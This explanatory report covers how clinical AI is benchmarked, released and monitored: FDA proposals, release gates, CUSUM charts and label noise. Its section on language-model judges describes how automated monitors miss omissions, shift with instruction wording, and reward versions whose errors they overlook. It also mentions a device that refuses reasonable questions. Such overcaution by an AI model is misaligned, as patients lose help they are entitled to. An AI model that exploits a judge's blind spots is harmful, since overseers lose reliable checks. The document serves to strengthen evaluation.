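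Generative devices can be tested before use on patients by *benchmarking*, which Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) describes as non-clinical testing with well-defined, reusable tests and datasets that measure performance at one point in time. According to the law firm WSGR, the tests would cover three areas: safety (whether the device avoids dangerous behaviour), clinical proficiency (whether it can do its task) and generalisability (whether it can still do its task when conditions vary). Devices that plan and carry out several steps on their own would face additional tests. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory services, gives examples of devices that would do badly on safety: one that sends every patient to the emergency department and one that refuses reasonable questions.

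The manufacturer would have to test the finished product, not only the language model inside it. The FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks have a further weakness, because the language model may have been trained on their questions.

The second stage is *clinical confirmation*, or evidence from real or realistic use. The options range from past patient data to a prospective study or randomised trial. Between these are silent deployment, conversations with actors who play patients, and clinicians' review of real cases. Riskier devices would need stronger evidence, but not every device would need a prospective study.

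The FDA has not yet settled much of the detail. It asks how manufacturers should choose sample sizes and whether they should compare a device with a panel of clinicians, a typical clinician, or the care patients would get without it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not matched levels of risk to levels of evidence. Lenz objects that the two stages are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. She also thinks the FDA should first have explained how manufacturers should set acceptance criteria for a product whose outputs vary.

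The FDA says its paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose policy. The paper also leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for these approaches. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500, which gave conflicting advice. The director of the FDA's digital health centre has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington warns that this could take months or years. A hospital can use the two stages to plan its own tests, but passing them does not mean a product has met an FDA standard.

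### Using a second model as the judge

Generative systems produce more text than clinicians can read. Shah and colleagues compared seven versions of Hyperscribe on their 823 cases, generating ten notes per case with each version, or about 57,000 notes in total. Reading them would have taken about 4,750 hours at five minutes each, so software scored them against criteria that clinicians had written. Generating and scoring the notes cost about $3,600 per version. Scoring the same cases every time also showed an improvement that the median did not. A quarter of the notes scored below about 50% to 58% in the first four versions, and below about 80% in the last three.

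A *judge* is a model that grades another system's output against written criteria. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on how judges fail, much of it from preprints. Omissions are the clearest weakness. In one study, eight judge designs detected added or altered facts well but were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. A judge may well pass an AI-written note that leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care when chest pain returns. Detection of omissions partly recovered when the researchers had each fact in the transcript checked against the note.

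High overall agreement with clinicians can hide such failures when unsafe notes are rare, just as overall accuracy can hide missed cases of sepsis. In a test of a paediatric decision-support system, judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. When asked for a pass or fail instead, the same judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

Judges are also sensitive to how their instructions are worded. In an audit of three commercial note-writing products, changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A team therefore has to finalise the judge's model, instructions and criteria before testing, and check the judge again if its supplier updates the model. Adding more judges may not help much. In the paediatric study, panels of several models agreed with physicians no better than the best single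 judge, and the models agreed with one another more than with the physicians.

The risk grows when a team uses the judge's scores to choose which version to release, because the team will tend to pick versions whose errors the judge overlooks. In one study, a prompt cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to the judge, but by 13.1 points according to a judge from a different family of models. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend a final comparison on sealed cases, with clinicians who don't know which version wrote which answer. They warn that a sealed set stops being independent once a team uses its results to guide revisions. Hyperscribe's seven versions were all tested on the same 823 cases, so its later scores may be somewhat inflated, although the largest gain came with newer underlying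 models and is probably real.

According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper requires a language model that judges test results to be as independent as a human expert doing the same job. Practice lags behind this requirement. A review of 49 healthcare studies that used language models as judges found that 13 had no human experts check the models.

The most useful check is for clinicians to read a random sample of the outputs that the judge passed, without seeing its verdicts. The sample has to be large to rule out rare errors. If the judge passes 900 of 1,000 notes and clinicians find no serious error in 100 of those, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%, or 27 of the 900. Lowering that limit to 1% would require reading about 300.

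## Deciding whether an updated version may be released

Tests give a hospital scores for a new version, and someone then has to decide whether the scores are good enough. A team that sets the standard after seeing the scores will tend to find reasons to release a version it has spent months building. The usual safeguard is a release gate, a set of rules that the hospital or manufacturer writes before the new version exists. A gate for the example sepsis model could have these rules:

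| Rule | Limit | If the new version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Safety floor | Finds at least 70 of 100 septic patients and flags no more than 250 of 1,000 patients | Reject |
| Margin | Sensitivity no more than 5 percentage points below the first released version | Reject |
| Subgroups | Finds at least half of the septic patients on surgical wards | Reject |
| Calibration | Slope between 0.8 and 1.2, intercept between −0.2 and 0.2 | Recalibrate and test again |
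| Drift | Current patients resemble those in the reference set | Clinicians review |

These limits are only examples, and clinicians would have to set the real ones.

A release gate needs a minimum standard as well as a comparison with the old version, because a new version can match the old one and still be poor. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, compared the old and new versions of Fibresolve, the lung-scan software described earlier, on 300 patients. Among patients whose lung capacity was still above 75% of the expected value, both versions found only 11.8% of the cases of pulmonary fibrosis. A gate that only compared the two versions would still pass the new one.

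The margin is the largest loss that clinicians will accept, and the team also has to decide how to allow for chance. Suppose the reference set contains 400 septic patients, and the released version finds 320 of them (80%). The new version misses 28 of those 320 but finds 20 others, for a total of 312 (78%). The measured loss of 2 points is within the margin of 5, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4, so the true loss could exceed the margin. A strict gate would hold the new version back until the team had tested it on more patients. Clinicians should also read the charts of the 28 patients whom only the released version found, in case they were the sickest.

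Chance is a bigger problem in subgroups. If 120 of the 400 septic patients were on surgical wards and the model finds 53% of them, that estimate is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way. A margin of 2 or 3 points for those wards would be meaningless, so the subgroup rule can catch only large failures unless the hospital collects many more surgical cases.

Calibration needs its own rule because, as described earlier, predicted risks can become inaccurate while AUROC stays the same.

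Written rules can't anticipate everything, so a named person should sign each release, preferably a clinician who did not build the model. That person should be able to refuse a version that passes, but not to release one that fails. Afdideh and colleagues recommend logging the scores, the limits in force, the data sets used and the reasons, so that a regulator can later check each decision.

The hospital should also keep the old version ready to run, with its threshold and data connections, in case the new one fails, and practise switching back before the release. If the old version is failing too, the hospital will need a procedure that doesn't depend on the model, such as routine sepsis screening by nurses.

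### Small losses that add up

The team has to measure the margin from a fixed standard because small losses can add up, as in the kidney-image example earlier. If each version's AUROC may be 0.02 lower than the last one's, five approved updates can lower it from 0.82 to 0.72. If the team compares each version with the original instead, the second update fails, at 0.78.

Drug trial researchers call this slow decline *bio-creep*. It can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They consider the risk greater for software because updates are quick and easy.

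In the main test, a manufacturer proposes a new version at each of 200 time points. A proposal is acceptable if its sensitivity and specificity are each no more than 5 points below those of the version it has to match, and at least one of them is higher. Each proposal is 2.5 points worse than the last on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that gets worse alternates. Each proposal is acceptable compared with the one before it, but after two steps both measures are 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposals improve for 15 rounds, then switch between worsening and improving every 10 rounds.

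| Approval rule | Final sensitivity, proposals slowly worsen | Final sensitivity, proposals improve and then swing |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with a limit on bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| The same, with a looser limit after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

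When the proposed updates were slowly getting worse, comparing each one only with the last version lowered sensitivity by about 7 points. Comparing only with the original prevented most of that loss, but it let the manufacturer lose later improvements, because a version could be much worse than its predecessor and still beat the original.

Feng and colleagues therefore propose two rules that require a new version to be acceptable against every version approved so far. Both rules also limit errors across the whole series of tests. If a manufacturer submits 15 worthless updates and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 54%. The stricter rule caps the expected number of bad approvals at a chosen level. They set it at 0.2 in any 15 rounds, or about one every 75 rounds. The other rule gives the manufacturer more room for error each time a version proves better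 than the previous benchmark. It suits a product that is improving quickly and can tolerate an occasional drop in performance.

Both rules assume that the patients stay much the same. When the researchers varied which of two versions was better over time, the stricter rule ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for a model that never changed. The gap averaged only 2.5 points over the whole simulation, but the rule had approved versions that looked good at the time and soon performed worse. The researchers suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic rule for the updates in between.

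*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) addresses changing patients more directly. The method starts with many approval strategies, from cautious to permissive, and gives more weight to those that have worked best on recent patients. It can also withhold a prediction and leave the decision to staff, which counts as a fixed penalty set by the hospital. If patients change gradually, the average prediction loss can't exceed that penalty plus a small margin. But the hospital needs confirmed diagnoses for a random sample of patients in every period, and the guarantee is only as good as its estimate of the harm from a missing prediction. If nurses have come to rely on the alert, withholding it could do more harm than the hospital assumed.

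### AEGIS, a gate in software

Afdideh and colleagues at the Karolinska Institute built AEGIS to run such a gate automatically. It uses three data sets: a training set that grows with every batch, a "golden" set that is the fixed reference set, and a "drifting" set that is the newest batch. The software uses the drifting set to check for changes before adding it to the training set.

The software then makes one of four decisions about the new version, checking the strictest conditions first. These were the main rules in the test on sepsis data:

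| Decision | Condition | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 65% | 1 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 66%, specificity below 60%, or sensitivity more than 1.5 points below the first approved version | 1 |
| Conditional approval | Between 30% and 70% of the monitored features have shifted | 1 |
| Approve | None of the above | 8 |

A separate alarm covers the version already in use, and it can go off whatever the decision about the new one.

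The test covered the initial model and ten updates, and the golden set held 4,067 patients. The software approved the initial model and the first five updates, all trained on real data from one hospital. Update 6 added patients from a second hospital and got conditional approval, because 41% of the features had shifted. Update 7 went to clinical review with a sensitivity of 70.2%, down from 72.3% for the initial model. Updates 8 and 9 passed. Update 10 was trained on the deliberately corrupted batch described earlier. Its sensitivity was 42.8%, and the software rejected it.

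The published results don't quite follow the published rules. Update 8 should also have gone to clinical review, because its sensitivity of 69.7% was lower than update 7's and 2.6 points below the initial model's, but the software approved it.

The 1.5-point tolerance is also very small for this data. If sepsis was as common in the golden set as in the initial training set (8.8%), the set contained about 360 septic patients, and 1.5 points is about five of them. Afdideh and colleagues consider simple cut-offs adequate for a set of 4,067 and recommend confidence intervals for sets smaller than about 500. But sensitivity depends only on the septic patients, so by that standard the sepsis test needed confidence intervals too.

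The comparison with the initial model covered only sensitivity. Update 9 raised sensitivity to 82.4% but cut specificity from 93.3% to 85.6%. On the ward of 1,000 patients, it would find 82 septic patients instead of 72 and raise about 130 false alarms instead of 60. That may be a good trade, but the nurses who answer the alerts should have a say in it, and the release gate also needs a margin for how much false alarms may increase.

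The simulation added every batch to the training set, whether or not the software approved the updated model. Rejecting update 10 kept a bad model out of use but left 25,000 corrupted records in a training set of about 49,000. A hospital that uses a gate like this should also remove the batch that caused the failure, or the next version will be trained on it again.

The simulation shows that the software can reach each of its four decisions. It can't show how often a real hospital would need them, because the researchers designed the last five batches to trigger particular outcomes. It also can't show whether the gate would protect patients, because no clinician carried out the clinical review, no staff acted on an alert, and the labels were available immediately. The model also used measurements from each patient's whole stay, some of which wouldn't exist yet when an early warning is needed.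 Afdideh and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and didn't measure how much staff time the gate would take.

### How a reference set ages and wears out

Afdideh and colleagues also tested AEGIS on software that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. They scored the software from 0 to 1 by how closely its outlines overlapped with experts'. The fixed reference set consisted of 200 patients scanned after treatment, while later updates added 1,251 scans taken before surgery. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.93 on incoming pre-surgery scans but fell from 0.74 to 0.70 on the reference set, and AEGIS rejected the last five updates.

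Whether those rejections were right depends on which patients the hospital treats. The later versions seem to have been better for patients awaiting surgery, but the reference set contained no such patients. A hospital that starts to see a new kind of patient has to add such patients to the reference set, with their own limits. Otherwise the gate will favour versions that suit the hospital's earlier patients.

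Fibresolve's reference set has the same problem. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, after a study of 300 patients with records from a collection spanning 2005 to 2018. The company tested the second version on the same 300 patients, and when it published the results in 2026, even the newest scans were about eight years old. Reusing the patients makes the comparison between versions fair, but it is weaker evidence of how either version performs on today's scanners and patients.

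Reusing a reference set makes its scores less reliable, even if its patients stay typical. Suppose a team tests 20 new versions on the same 246 septic patients, and each version has the same true sensitivity as the current one, 80%. Each score has a standard error of about 2.6 points. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of the 20 will score about 85% on average, and a team that releases it will think sensitivity has risen by 5 points when it hasn't changed. Versions of one model usually make similar mistakes, which shrinks this effect, but a team that uses its test results to guide changes can also unintentionally tune the model to the test set.

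One defence is to split the reference set. The team uses one part freely during development and keeps the other sealed until it scores the final candidate. Another is to replace some of the oldest cases every year with recent ones that experts have labelled without seeing the model's output. Scores from different years are then no longer directly comparable, because the new cases may be harder to diagnose, so the team also runs the original version on the new cases for comparison.

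Feng and colleagues' rules judge a new version against the old ones by testing them together on newly arrived patients, whereas AEGIS keeps the patients and the original score fixed. A hospital that follows Feng and colleagues' rules still needs an absolute floor. If the original version finds only 73% of the new septic patients and the candidate finds 69%, the candidate is within a 5-point margin of the original but below the example gate's 70% floor.

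### Change-control plans in the United States

The FDA assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so a manufacturer that changes it generally has to apply again, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The agency proposed an alternative for AI in 2019, issued final guidance in December 2024 and published the current edition in August 2025. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan with its application and then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each. The plan should have three parts:

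| Part | What it contains | Example for the sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The changes the manufacturer intends to make | Retrain the weights twice a year, with the same inputs |
| Modification protocol | How it will develop, validate and introduce each change | The data checks, the tests and the release gate |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes | More false alarms on surgical wards, and the test that would detect them |

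The guidance applies to all three main routes to the US market, from devices that resemble an existing product to those with the highest risk. A plan gives no general permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a flowchart in the guidance to help manufacturers work out when a change needs a new application.

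Manufacturers still have to choose how much accuracy an update may lose. Fibresolve's plan limited any loss of sensitivity or specificity to 10 percentage points against the authorised version, a margin the company took from the lower end of the first version's confidence interval. The first version found 41% of cases among the 300 patients, so a later version could have a true sensitivity as low as 31% and still be within the margin. The second version found 44.6%, and the confidence interval for the change ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. Most of the researchers worked for the company.

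The plan also required the company to compare the versions in subgroups. The published subgroup results are exploratory, and some groups are very small. Only eight of the 29 patients without a lung-function measurement had the disease, and the software falls back on the old version for patients without that measurement.

Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch reports that 90% of the 43 plans mentioned earlier listed modifications, 83% included a protocol, 74% a way of notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. Among the devices with a notification plan, 70% notified users through changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 33% showed a notice in the software. A nurse who uses the sepsis alert every day could easily miss a new version, so the hospital should ask its supplier for direct notice.

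*Predetermined Change Control Plans* describes the FDA's recommendation that each plan's public summary include the performance requirements for an update. A hospital can compare these with its own release requirements before it buys the product. The plans cover only a manufacturer's intentional changes. According to *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI*, they give less structure for unplanned changes, such as drift in an unmodified model.

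### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, the official check that it meets the legal requirements, after any "substantial modification". Changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial if the provider defined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

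*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies two gaps. The Act doesn't specify how precisely the provider must define the changes, and its concept of a substantial modification has no direct equivalent in the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which applies to the same products. A manufacturer could therefore avoid a new assessment under one law and still need one under the other.

Article 15(4) requires providers to design systems that keep learning in a way that removes, or reduces as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the data the system uses later. Providers must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. The wording fits the self-fulfilling loop, in which false alarms become recorded cases, but it fits the self-defeating loop less clearly, because in that loop the model's output was right and the treatment changed the outcome. The article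 sets no test or limit for either loop, so a manufacturer would have to propose its own, such as an estimate of how many labels the model has influenced.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply from 2 August 2027 to AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Anyone planning an update for the European market can check the consolidated text for the date in force.

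### Locked models or continuous learning

The argument for continuous learning is that a locked model can get worse as its surroundings change, and delays in updating it harm patients. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*, argue that Europe's emphasis on checks before release makes outdated models more likely to stay in use. The American approach allows faster updates but shifts more of the risk to after release, when drift may go undetected. Europe's revised product liability rules expand manufacturers' duties to update, so leaving a model unchanged also carries legal risk.

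Feng and colleagues' simulations show that caution in releasing updates can lower a model's sensitivity. In one, a manufacturer kept retraining a model on a growing set of patients. Averaged over 40 rounds, sensitivity was 57% if the model never changed, 83% under their stricter approval rule and 92% if every update went straight into use. The first version had trained on only 20 patients, so almost any update was an improvement. A hospital with a mature model would gain much less.

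The case for locking a model is that a hospital can test it once and know what it is using, and clinicians can learn where it goes wrong. Health Data Management's *Researchers call on regulators to reduce risks of AI in medicine* reports a warning that subtle, often unrecognised changes can lead to large and costly mistakes. The researchers it quotes want regulators to focus on whether a system treats similar patients similarly. A model that learns every day could give two patients with the same results different risks in the same week.

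Much of the disagreement comes down to how quickly a hospital can test a new version. The example hospital needs about two and a half months to collect enough septic patients for a reliable estimate of sensitivity. A model that learned every day would go through about 75 versions in that time, and the hospital would not have good evidence about any of them. It could instead score each version on a fixed reference set, but using the same set 365 times a year would make the scores unreliable.

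Daily learning would also have to perform much better than periodic updates to justify this loss of evidence. Even at the Perth children's hospital described earlier, where labels arrived quickly, weekly retraining was statistically no better than monthly retraining. Most of the benefit came from updating at all, and a monthly schedule leaves time for a release gate.

Sudden changes, such as a new analyser or a pandemic, are the strongest argument for releasing updates faster. In the United States, a manufacturer can prepare for them by including recalibration in its change-control plan, along with the test that each correction must pass. It can then correct the predicted risks as soon as it has enough confirmed diagnoses, without a new application to the FDA.

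## Watching accuracy in use and responding when it falls

Confirmed diagnoses arrive late, so a hospital or manufacturer that wants to correct a model quickly has to start by monitoring weaker signals that are available sooner.

### Signals in the order they arrive

| Signal | When a hospital can see it | Example on the sepsis ward | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or late inputs | Same day | 30% of patients have no lactate result instead of 10% | Values that arrive on time but are wrong |
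| Shifts in inputs | Days to weeks | Average lactate rises by 10% | A change in what the same values mean |
| Shifts in outputs and staff responses | Days to weeks | The model flags 28% of patients instead of 20% | Whether the extra alerts are right |
| Accuracy | Days to months, once outcomes are known | 32 of 100 alerts are right instead of 40 | Cases that nobody diagnosed or that treatment prevented |

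The simplest check is whether the model ran at all. The Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it built for its own radiologists and that run more than 10,000 times a week (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026, *State of the AI*). A weekly email lists how often each one ran. The count for an algorithm that maps nerve pathways in the brain dropped to zero because someone had renamed a type of MRI scan and the software no longer recognised it. Before formal monitoring began in 2024, radiologists often had to report missing results themselves, which delayed their work.

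On the sepsis ward, staff could count each day how many patients had no lactate result when the model scored them. In Kopanitsa's four systems, missing and late inputs were most strongly associated with worsening calibration. But counting missing results won't detect a wrong value that arrives on time.

To catch wrong values, a hospital needs a record of what a model's inputs normally look like. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a statement by five radiology societies, suggests making this record when the hospital accepts the model and re-evaluating the model if its inputs begin to differ from that record. Mayo's software sends an alert when a new scanner model appears or a measurement falls outside the range seen before.

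This check is worth doing even when accuracy is stable. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested three detection methods on chest X-rays that changed naturally when COVID-19 appeared, and on images altered artificially. A model's performance was a poor guide to whether its inputs had shifted. How well the methods worked depended heavily on the number of images and on the patients' characteristics, so a small hospital could miss a shift that a large one would detect.

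The share of patients flagged each day is also available immediately. Guan and colleagues suggest also tracking the model's confidence and how often it gives each answer. If the sepsis model starts to flag 28% of patients instead of 20%, the ward may have sicker patients or a faulty analyser, and staff can't tell which from the share alone.

Staff feedback adds human judgement, but only from those who give it. At the Montreal Heart Institute, clinicians can rate each result from the angiogram models described earlier. Over 13 weeks they rated 14.9% of the reports, and 498 of the 638 ratings (78.1%) were positive, according to Kadoury and colleagues. Of the 140 negative ratings, 41 cited a clinically important missed finding. Kadoury and colleagues caution against reading the approval rate as an unbiased estimate of accuracy, because clinicians review flagged and disputed cases more often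 than others.

Responses can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. At Mayo, responses to one algorithm rose suddenly because a single new user was responding to its results by mistake while looking for another algorithm's results.

Only outcomes show whether the model's answers were right. In radiology, Brady and colleagues suggest comparing the model's answers with the radiologist's final report, which is available long before a biopsy or a second scan. This works only while a radiologist reads the scan. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British paper, discusses software that would clear normal X-rays by itself. The paper suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software has called normal, because the usual audits of disagreements between readers would no longer be possible.

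### A chart that adds up small shortfalls

A gradual decline may never produce a single alarming month. A *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, detects it by adding up small shortfalls. On the example ward, 40 of every 100 alerts are right. After each new group of 100 alerts, the team counts how many were right and updates a running total:

new total = old total + (40 − right alerts) − 3

The 3 allows for ordinary variation. If the result is below zero, the team resets the total to zero so a period of good results can't hide a later decline. The team acts when the total passes 10.

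| Period | Right alerts per 100 | Shortfall from 40 | Shortfall minus the allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 33 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 32 | 8 | 5 | 12 |

The third period triggers the chart, although none of the three results is alarming by itself. An unchanged model would get 32 or fewer alerts right in about 6% of periods by chance. A rule triggered only by counts of 30 or fewer would have missed the decline. If the third period had had 45 correct alerts, the total would have returned to zero.

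A ward that admits 1,000 patients a month produces 100 alerts in about two weeks. The chart would therefore trigger six weeks after the decline began, plus the time the last diagnoses take to arrive.

The allowance and the limit determine how often the chart gives a false alarm. With these settings, it would give one about every 70 periods, or roughly every three years, if the model's accuracy hadn't changed. If the true figure fell to 34 right alerts per 100, the chart would take about four periods to trigger, on average. Lowering the limit from 10 to 5 would cut this to two or three periods, but false alarms would then come about every eight months.

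One false alarm every three years is tolerable for a single chart, but a hospital with ten models and five charts for each would get about three false alarms every two months. Staff who investigate that many may stop taking alarms seriously, so it's better to chart only the measures that someone would act on.

Repeating an ordinary significance test every month causes more trouble because the errors add up, as they do over a series of approvals. At a 5% error rate, monthly tests have a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should monitor with tests designed to be statistically valid and to need few labels, with separate tests for changes in the data and for losses of accuracy. They cite a review that found that only 9%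 of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

The example chart counts only alerts, so the team needs a second chart for septic patients whom the model didn't flag. It also relies on sepsis staying equally common. If sepsis became half as common, as in the earlier example, the chart would raise an alarm at once, although the model was no worse at recognising it. A *risk-adjusted* chart avoids some of these alarms by replacing the fixed 40 with a number calculated from each period's patients. Statisticians developed such charts to monitor surgeons, whose results also depend on how ill their patients are.

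### Small groups and how often to look

Charts are slow to show a decline in small groups. Suppose 40 of the 200 monthly alerts come from surgical wards. Collecting 100 surgical alerts would take two and a half months, so a decline over three such periods would take seven and a half months to show. At 30 septic surgical patients a month, about 225 would pass through those wards in that time.

Shorter periods don't solve the problem, because a count of 8 correct alerts out of 20 varies too much by chance. A clinician could instead read the chart of every septic surgical patient the model missed, about 14 a month, and look for a pattern. Davis and colleagues suggest that small hospitals could monitor models together through the networks they already use to exchange health records. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tests a shared monitoring service, but only in simulation.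 Monitoring hospitals together reveals a shared problem sooner, but it can hide one that affects a single hospital.

How often a team checks a tool should depend on how quickly signs of a fault appear and how much harm the fault could do. Mayo checks daily for technical failures and weekly for trends in use and inputs, and it reviews each algorithm with its users once a year. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* recommends sorting tools by risk to decide how closely to monitor them, partly because existing frameworks are too burdensome for hospitals with few resources. A sepsis alert would need daily checks, while a tool that predicts missed appointments might need them only every few months.

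### Diagnoses that arrive late

A chart can give a false alarm if the team fills it in too early. If 40 of 100 alerts were right but the laboratory has confirmed only 30 of those cases when the team counts, the shortfall looks like 10, and two such periods bring the chart's total to 14. The team should wait until nearly all the diagnoses for a period are in, and record how many are still outstanding.

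For conditions that take months to confirm, a hospital may use a stand-in label instead of the confirmed diagnosis. A common one in radiology comes from a language model that reads each radiologist's report and records whether it mentions, say, a lung nodule. These labels are cheap and quick to produce, but their errors distort the measured accuracy of the system the hospital is monitoring.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation*, simulated this with 10,000 cases. When 10% of patients had the disease, and the language model found every case but wrongly labelled 10% of healthy patients as ill, a perfect diagnostic system appeared to have a sensitivity of only 53%. The arithmetic is easy to follow on 1,000 patients. The language model correctly labels the 100 ill patients and wrongly adds 90 of the 900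 healthy ones. The diagnostic system flags only the 100 who are ill, and 100 out of 190 is 53%. (The paper's abstract links the 53% to a labeller with 95% specificity, but its results section gives 90%, and a 95% labeller would produce 69%.)

Measured sensitivity was less distorted for common conditions. With 30% of patients ill, it never fell below 79%, even when the labels also missed a tenth of the true cases. With 90% of patients ill, the distortion shifted to specificity, and a labeller that missed a tenth of the cases cut the perfect system's measured specificity to about 53%. For rare findings, a hospital should therefore choose a labeller that seldom reports a disease that isn't there, even if it misses a few cases.

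The distortion varies with the share of patients who have the disease, so it can cause false alarms even on a chart that tracks only change. If that share fell from 10% to 5%, the perfect system's measured sensitivity would fall from 53% to 34%, and the chart would trigger even though the system's accuracy had not changed.

Errors in the labels can also make a system look better than it is, if the system makes the same errors. In one of Chavoshi and colleagues' examples, a system with a true sensitivity of 80% could have a measured sensitivity anywhere from 61.8% to 81.6%, depending on how much its errors overlapped with those in the labels.

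Newer language models read reports more accurately than most of the simulated labellers, but the reports also contain errors. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels in a Large-Scale Chest CT* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 looked for 18 kinds of abnormality in chest CT reports and had an F1 score of 95.1% against labels that radiologists made from 100 of the same reports. Both sets of labels record what the original radiologist wrote, so a nodule that the radiologist overlooked is missing from both.

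The most efficient check is for experts to review the scans where the stand-in label and the system disagree. In the example with 1,000 patients, they would review 90 scans and find the label wrong every time. They should also review a random sample of the scans where the two agree, in case both are wrong.

### Systems that write text

Software that drafts notes or answers questions doesn't produce alerts that a hospital can simply count as right or wrong. Instead, clinicians can read a random sample of its output each week and record serious errors. If 2% of notes omit something important and clinicians read 50 a week, they will find no such note in about 36% of weeks. If the rate doubles to 4%, they will find none in about 13% of weeks. One week's sample therefore gives little information about the error rate, and the team should add up the results over time, as in the sepsis chart.

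Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reporting the random sample separately from any extra review of high-risk cases, because including the extra cases would make errors look more common than they are. If an AI judge blocks some drafts, the sample should include both blocked and passed drafts.

A hospital can also give the system the same questions every week to detect changes like those in GPT-4's answers to the radiology exam, described earlier. The team can separate real changes from ordinary variation the same way it does after a supplier's update.

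When an AI judge scores the system's output, a falling score may mean that the judge has changed. Scores can also stay steady while the notes get worse, if the judge doesn't check for what is missing. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest scoring a fixed set of clinician-labelled cases again at intervals and pairing this with clinicians' review of new ones. Three comparisons help to find the cause:

| Comparison | Likely cause if the results get worse |
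|---|---|
| The judge scores the same stored notes again | The judge has changed |
| The system writes new notes from the same old recordings, and the same judge scores them | The system has changed |
| Clinicians read a random sample of this week's notes | If the other two results are steady, the patients have changed or the judge overlooks the error |

The fixed cases have to stay hidden from the people who adjust the system, as does the sealed part of a reference set. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper also suggests that manufacturers could repeat their benchmarks after modifying a generative device.

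### What to do when an alarm sounds

Many organisations collect monitoring signals without deciding how to respond to them. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems in several industries and found that the proposed mechanisms rarely linked warning signals to the people responsible for acting on them. Few of the studies had tested the mechanisms in realistic use. A hospital should write down how it will respond to an alarm before the first one occurs, including who has the authority to switch the model off at night.

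The team first checks whether the fall is real. It confirms that all the diagnoses have arrived, that the definition of the outcome hasn't changed, and that the count covers the same wards as before. At Vanderbilt, a sudden rise in false alarms came from a decision to use the suicide-risk model on many more patients.

The next step is to find the cause, and single cases can be misleading. Mayo has a model that outlines the arteries of the neck and the base of the brain so that specialists can turn the outlines into 3D images. During 2024 it failed increasingly often. Staff reported each failure, but every case seemed different, and the running average of the failure rate stayed below 5%, which hid the rise in the monthly figures.

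When the team pooled a year of failures, it found that most came from scans taken on a new type of CT scanner. Further analysis showed that the cause was file size, since many of the new scans had more pixels and thinner slices than the model could process.

If the fault could harm patients, the hospital should restrict or suspend the model before finding the cause. A restriction is enough when the team knows which patients are affected. Mayo stopped sending the artery model images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 millimetres, and kept using it for the rest. Specialists outlined the excluded scans by hand, which took a median of 44 minutes, compared with 19 when they had the model's draft. However, the failing jobs had often run for over an hour before they stopped.

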